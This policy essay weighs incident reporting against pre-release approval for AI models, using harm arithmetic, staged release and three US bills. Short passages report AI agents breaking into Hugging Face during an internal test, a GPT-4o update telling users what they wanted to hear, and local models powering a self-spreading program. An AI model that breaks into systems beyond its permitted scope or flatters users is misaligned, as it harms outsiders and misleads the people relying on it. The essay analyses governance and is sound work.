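Laws on reporting AI incidents mostly overlook these gaps. Matias and Zhang (2026), writing for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argue for broader, independent reporting in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. New York's RAISE Act covers developers of models that took enormous computing power to train, but a small model with the right tools can also do damage. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines can power a program that spreads itself between devices.

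Matias and Zhang would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. They also want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model can't report uses it can't see. The chain could include hosts, companies that build products on the model, and businesses that use those products. They call for common standards for reports, cheaper ways to file them, and strong rules on conflicts of interest, because the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

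Model hosts and businesses that run AI agents hold information about dangerous uses, so a rule could require them to report it. To keep the number of reports manageable, the rule could start with hosts and with businesses whose agents can move money or control important equipment. It would still miss criminals who run models privately, so victims and the public would need a way to report too.

Supporters of open models reply that openness also makes dangers easier to find. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists the ability to audit a model among the reasons people adopt open models. Researchers can test a downloaded model as often as they like without risking a ban. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found open-weight models in 44% of 2026 research papers that used a single family of language models, and in 87% of those that used several. A US government institute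 was able to identify Zhipu's model as the most capable open-weight model yet at cyberattacks.

This is a good argument about flaws and abilities, which outsiders can find by testing. It is much weaker for uses that people invent later, because someone with a model's files can't see what a stranger is doing with another copy. Outside testing also can't fix the copies already in circulation, though it can help the developer make the next version safer and help defenders learn what to prepare for.

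## Which risks call for approval before release?

Testing a model after its files are public is too late to stop a dangerous ability from spreading. Approval before release could stop it, but it also holds back useful products, and evaluators can't foresee everything people will do with them. Approval is worth these drawbacks for a fairly small group of risks, which simple arithmetic can help identify.

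### Harm before a fix

If harmful uses arrive at a steady rate, then roughly:

harm before a fix = n × h × (D + R)

Here n is the number of harmful uses a day, h is the harm each one does, and D and R are the detection and response delays in days. Monitoring and incident reports reduce D, and planning the response in advance can reduce R.

This leaves out the first harmful use. The detection delay starts with that use, so faster discovery can't prevent it. Counting it separately gives:

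harm before a fix = h × [1 + n × (D + R)]

The extra 1 hardly matters for common harms, but it can matter more than anything else for rare and severe ones. The table compares two invented cases, a chatbot that gives wrong tax advice and a model that helps someone carry out a biological attack.

| | Wrong tax advice | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful uses after the first | 2,000 a day | One every 1,000 days on average |
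| Harm per use | $40 | 10,000 deaths |
| Detection plus response delay | 25 days | 100 days |
| Average harm before a fix | About $2 million | 11,000 deaths |
| Harm if the fix were instant | $40 | 10,000 deaths |

Halving the delay in the tax case saves about $1 million, and the company can refund its customers. In the other case, it saves 500 lives on average, but the first attack still kills 10,000 people. When a company can expect far less than one further harmful use before the fix, discovering the problem after release can prevent little of the harm.

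Approval must also be worth its cost. Suppose it delays a model by 30 days, and each day's delay costs users $1 million in lost benefits. Spending $30 million to prevent $2 million in tax mistakes makes no sense, even if evaluators catch every fault. In general, approval is worthwhile if:

p × c × L > K

Here p is the chance that the model would lead to the harm, c is the chance that evaluators would notice and stop it, L is the loss and K is the cost of approval. If p is 1 in 1,000 for the attack and society values each life at $10 million, c would need to be at least 30%. If the attack would kill a million people, 0.3% would be enough.

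The formula's weak point is p, which nobody can measure for an event that has never happened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI could cause severe and possibly irreversible harm, but acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely this is. People who think p is 1 in 100 will reach the opposite conclusion from people who think it is 1 in a million, even though they use the same formula.

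### When faster discovery doesn't help

The formula also assumes a steady rate of harm, but some harms accelerate. If a self-spreading program like the one from University of Toronto researchers doubled the number of infected machines every hour, it would go from one machine to a million in 20 hours. Suppose those were all the vulnerable machines, and defenders needed three days to find and stop the program. Cutting their response time to a day and a half would not prevent any infections, because every vulnerable machine would already be infected.

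Approval is also more valuable for open-weight models, because their makers can't recall them and may never be able to stop deliberate misuse. Regulators could treat hosting a model and publishing its weights as separate decisions. A company might get permission to host a model now and to publish its weights a year later, after people had used it under supervision.

### Objections to approval

Evaluators can't list uses that nobody has invented. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* argues that audits before release may not prevent every incident, partly because new abilities can emerge afterwards. These are strong reasons not to try to approve every use of a general-purpose model, but weaker reasons not to test for a few known dangers. An evaluator can check whether a model helps a novice make a particular pathogen without predicting what millions of other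 people will ask it.

Even these narrow tests are immature. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that adequate tests don't yet exist and that nobody can say when a model has been tested enough to count as safe. Evaluators also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that an approval requirement has force only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, can keep pace with every major release. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and a team needs six weeks to assess one. Two teams could assess about 17 of the 30 models that year. The other 13 would have to wait, or the tests would have to be shorter.

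The US government's recent decisions show how approval can go wrong. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Four members of Congress asked the department to explain its legal authority and share its technical evaluations and review process (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that a legal technology company sued, arguing that the controls did "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its developers in Canada. Dean Ball, who wrote much of the administration's AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, said its approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself".

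Export controls differ from approval before release, and both the company and Ball had an interest in looser rules. But a developer can't prepare for a test whose criteria it doesn't know. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's framework as a licensing system in practice, and notes that the government still had not published it by mid-October.

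Approval can favour large companies because much of its cost is fixed. A $20 million application would take 0.2% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 40% at one that earns $50 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI supported licensing for powerful models in 2023. A leading company can have a commercial reason to support licensing, though it may still be the right policy. Lawmakers could base fees on revenue or exempt small developers, but an exemption would be a mistake if a small developer's model had the same dangerous abilities as a large company's.

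Passing a test can also make people less careful. Suppose 10 new models have a hidden fault, and the approval process stops six of them. If the company and regulator then relax and take three times as long to find the fault in the other four, those four do as much harm as 12 would have done with normal monitoring, which is slightly worse than releasing all 10 without approval. This matters mainly for harms that accumulate over time. For a catastrophe that happens all at once, stopping six of the 10 models is a large gain even if monitoring gets worse. The remedy is to make monitoring a condition of approval, so that a company that stops monitoring loses permission to sell the model.

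A rule that applies only at public release can also come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before anyone could have applied to release the models involved. Requiring approval before internal use would help only if evaluators properly contained their own tests, since those tests could otherwise cause the harm that approval was meant to prevent.

### Collingridge's dilemma

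*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge, describes a problem for both sides of this argument. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Requiring approval before release therefore means making decisions when the technology is easiest to control but least understood, while waiting to discover problems after release provides more evidence but makes them harder to fix.

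The dilemma applies only partly to hosted AI, because a company can still replace a model after hundreds of millions of people have used it. But replacing a model can be hard when users are attached to it. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o because users complained.

Bommasani and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the history of the internet, whose early design choices shaped what later policymakers could do. They recommend assessing risks early enough to affect a system's design. Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, because predictions will often be wrong. For AI, that suggests being strictest about irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's files, and more relaxed about trials that can be stopped quickly.

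### Staged release

Staged release is meant to avoid the dilemma by giving a model to a few people first and widening access as evidence accumulates. In the tax example, starting with 1% of users would reduce the wrong answers from 2,000 a day to 20. The fault would probably take longer to notice with so few cases. But even if detection took 80 days instead of 20, and the response still took five, the total loss would be $68,000 instead of $2 million.

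The rule of three can help a company decide how quickly to widen access. If n sessions pass without a serious failure, the next m sessions should produce no more than about 3m/n serious failures, at 95% confidence. After 30,000 sessions without one, a company can expect at most about 30 in the next 300,000 sessions, or at most about 3,000 if it goes straight to 30 million. Widening access in several moderate steps is therefore much safer than going from one small trial to a full launch.

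This works only if the early users resemble the later ones, and companies often choose early users because they are unusually trustworthy. In 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI first previewed GPT-5.6 with a small group of trusted partners. The Center for American Progress quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this "bad news" because the company had planned to open access immediately. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

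It isn't clear what the preview revealed, or whether the partners' findings affected the decision. Partners of this kind can find software flaws and judge whether a model helps with skilled work. They are much less likely to find out how a fraudster would use the model or how it would affect a lonely teenager. A government that asks for a preview should require the company to publish how many people took part, what they tried and what changed as a result. The company could withhold details of any dangerous flaw. Without this published record, a delay of several weeks may produce very little evidence.

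Testing with more typical users won't necessarily catch more harms. Ordinary users liked OpenAI's GPT-4o update in a trial before its launch, but their approval couldn't show that it was telling some of them what they wanted to hear. Each stage needs a list of harms to look for and results that would stop the rollout, as well as a way for users and their families to report harms that aren't on the list.

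Staged release, in which a small share of users get access first, also gives little protection against a single catastrophic use. If one of a million users wants to build a biological weapon, a random 1% sample will miss that person 99% of the time, so a first stage without incidents is almost no evidence that wider release is safe. Identity checks can keep attackers out of the first stage, but that protection ends when access opens to everyone.

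### Three bills in Congress

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring the largest developers to submit their models for testing by the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. By December 2026 Congress had three newer proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

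| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Check before release | Government approval | No binding federal safety standards | Tests against federal standards, also before internal use |
| Who examines models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |

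Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Its approval requirement makes most sense if some harms would happen before anyone could discover and stop them. It would also turn the administration's current practice into law, which could give companies published criteria and a way to appeal. The main danger is that it could cover too many models. If "advanced" includes every leading chatbot, people would have to wait for many improvements that pose no new catastrophic risk.

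The FRONTIER Act relies more on noticing danger in time. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, which Trahan has since revised. Under that version, the largest developers would hire a licensed outside verifier with continuing access to their records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A full finding would allow 90 days, and the Secretary could renew the order only with new evidence.

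That timetable could stop an attack that takes weeks to prepare, but it is far too slow for one that takes three hours. The verifier would also have to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FDA can base that judgement on trial results, but the verifier would have no comparable evidence for p. The July version required outside verification only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. This spares startups the cost but leaves their models without the same check.

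Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this approach because it avoids writing technical standards into law, where they could soon become outdated. That is a good reason to let a regulator update the tests, but it doesn't settle whether a company should have to pass them before release. Private verifiers also need to be independent of the companies that hire them, and the July bill would have had a federal auditor report on their independence every year. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers.

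The SAFE AI Act relies least on discovering problems after release. Government evaluators would examine models before companies used them even internally, and CAISI could limit how fast the models' abilities grow. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Such limits make sense if AI could improve faster than people can notice problems and respond. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it is a weaker deterrent against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

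Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes these orders as a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Until the later measures start, the bill would depend on someone discovering such a danger first, although those measures are based on the view that this kind of discovery is too slow.

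### Evidence and resilience

Bommasani and colleagues wrote the California report at Governor Newsom's request and did not support or oppose any bill. They recommend using several kinds of evidence, including simulations and attacks by testers, so that lawmakers don't have to wait for harm to occur. They also want systems for reporting harm after release, since even perfectly designed policies can't prevent all of it. This combination makes sense if officials learn of most harms soon enough to act but must anticipate a few severe ones. In the report's summary, they don't specify how quickly harms would have to be discovered, so a supporter of any of the three bills could cite it.

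Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's lead writers, has since argued for a different emphasis in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) the most neglected defence against AI risks.

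If they are right about the pace, institutions will usually have time to notice a new harm and adapt, even if discovery takes months. Resilience can also help when nobody discovers the danger, because it reduces the harm per use, h, whichever model is responsible. Suppose better disease detection and faster vaccines cut the deaths in the invented attack from 10,000 to 2,000. The expected loss without approval would fall to $20 million, so a $30 million approval process would no longer be worthwhile, even if it caught every dangerous model. If the same measures cut a million deaths to 200,000, approval would still be worthwhile even if evaluators had only a 1.5% chance of catching the danger.

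The argument about pace is least convincing for cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. It is easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked, so AI may improve quickly at attacks while hospitals and small businesses still take months to install updates. Attackers also don't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. Resilience takes years to build, so a country that plans to rely on it needs other protection in the meantime.
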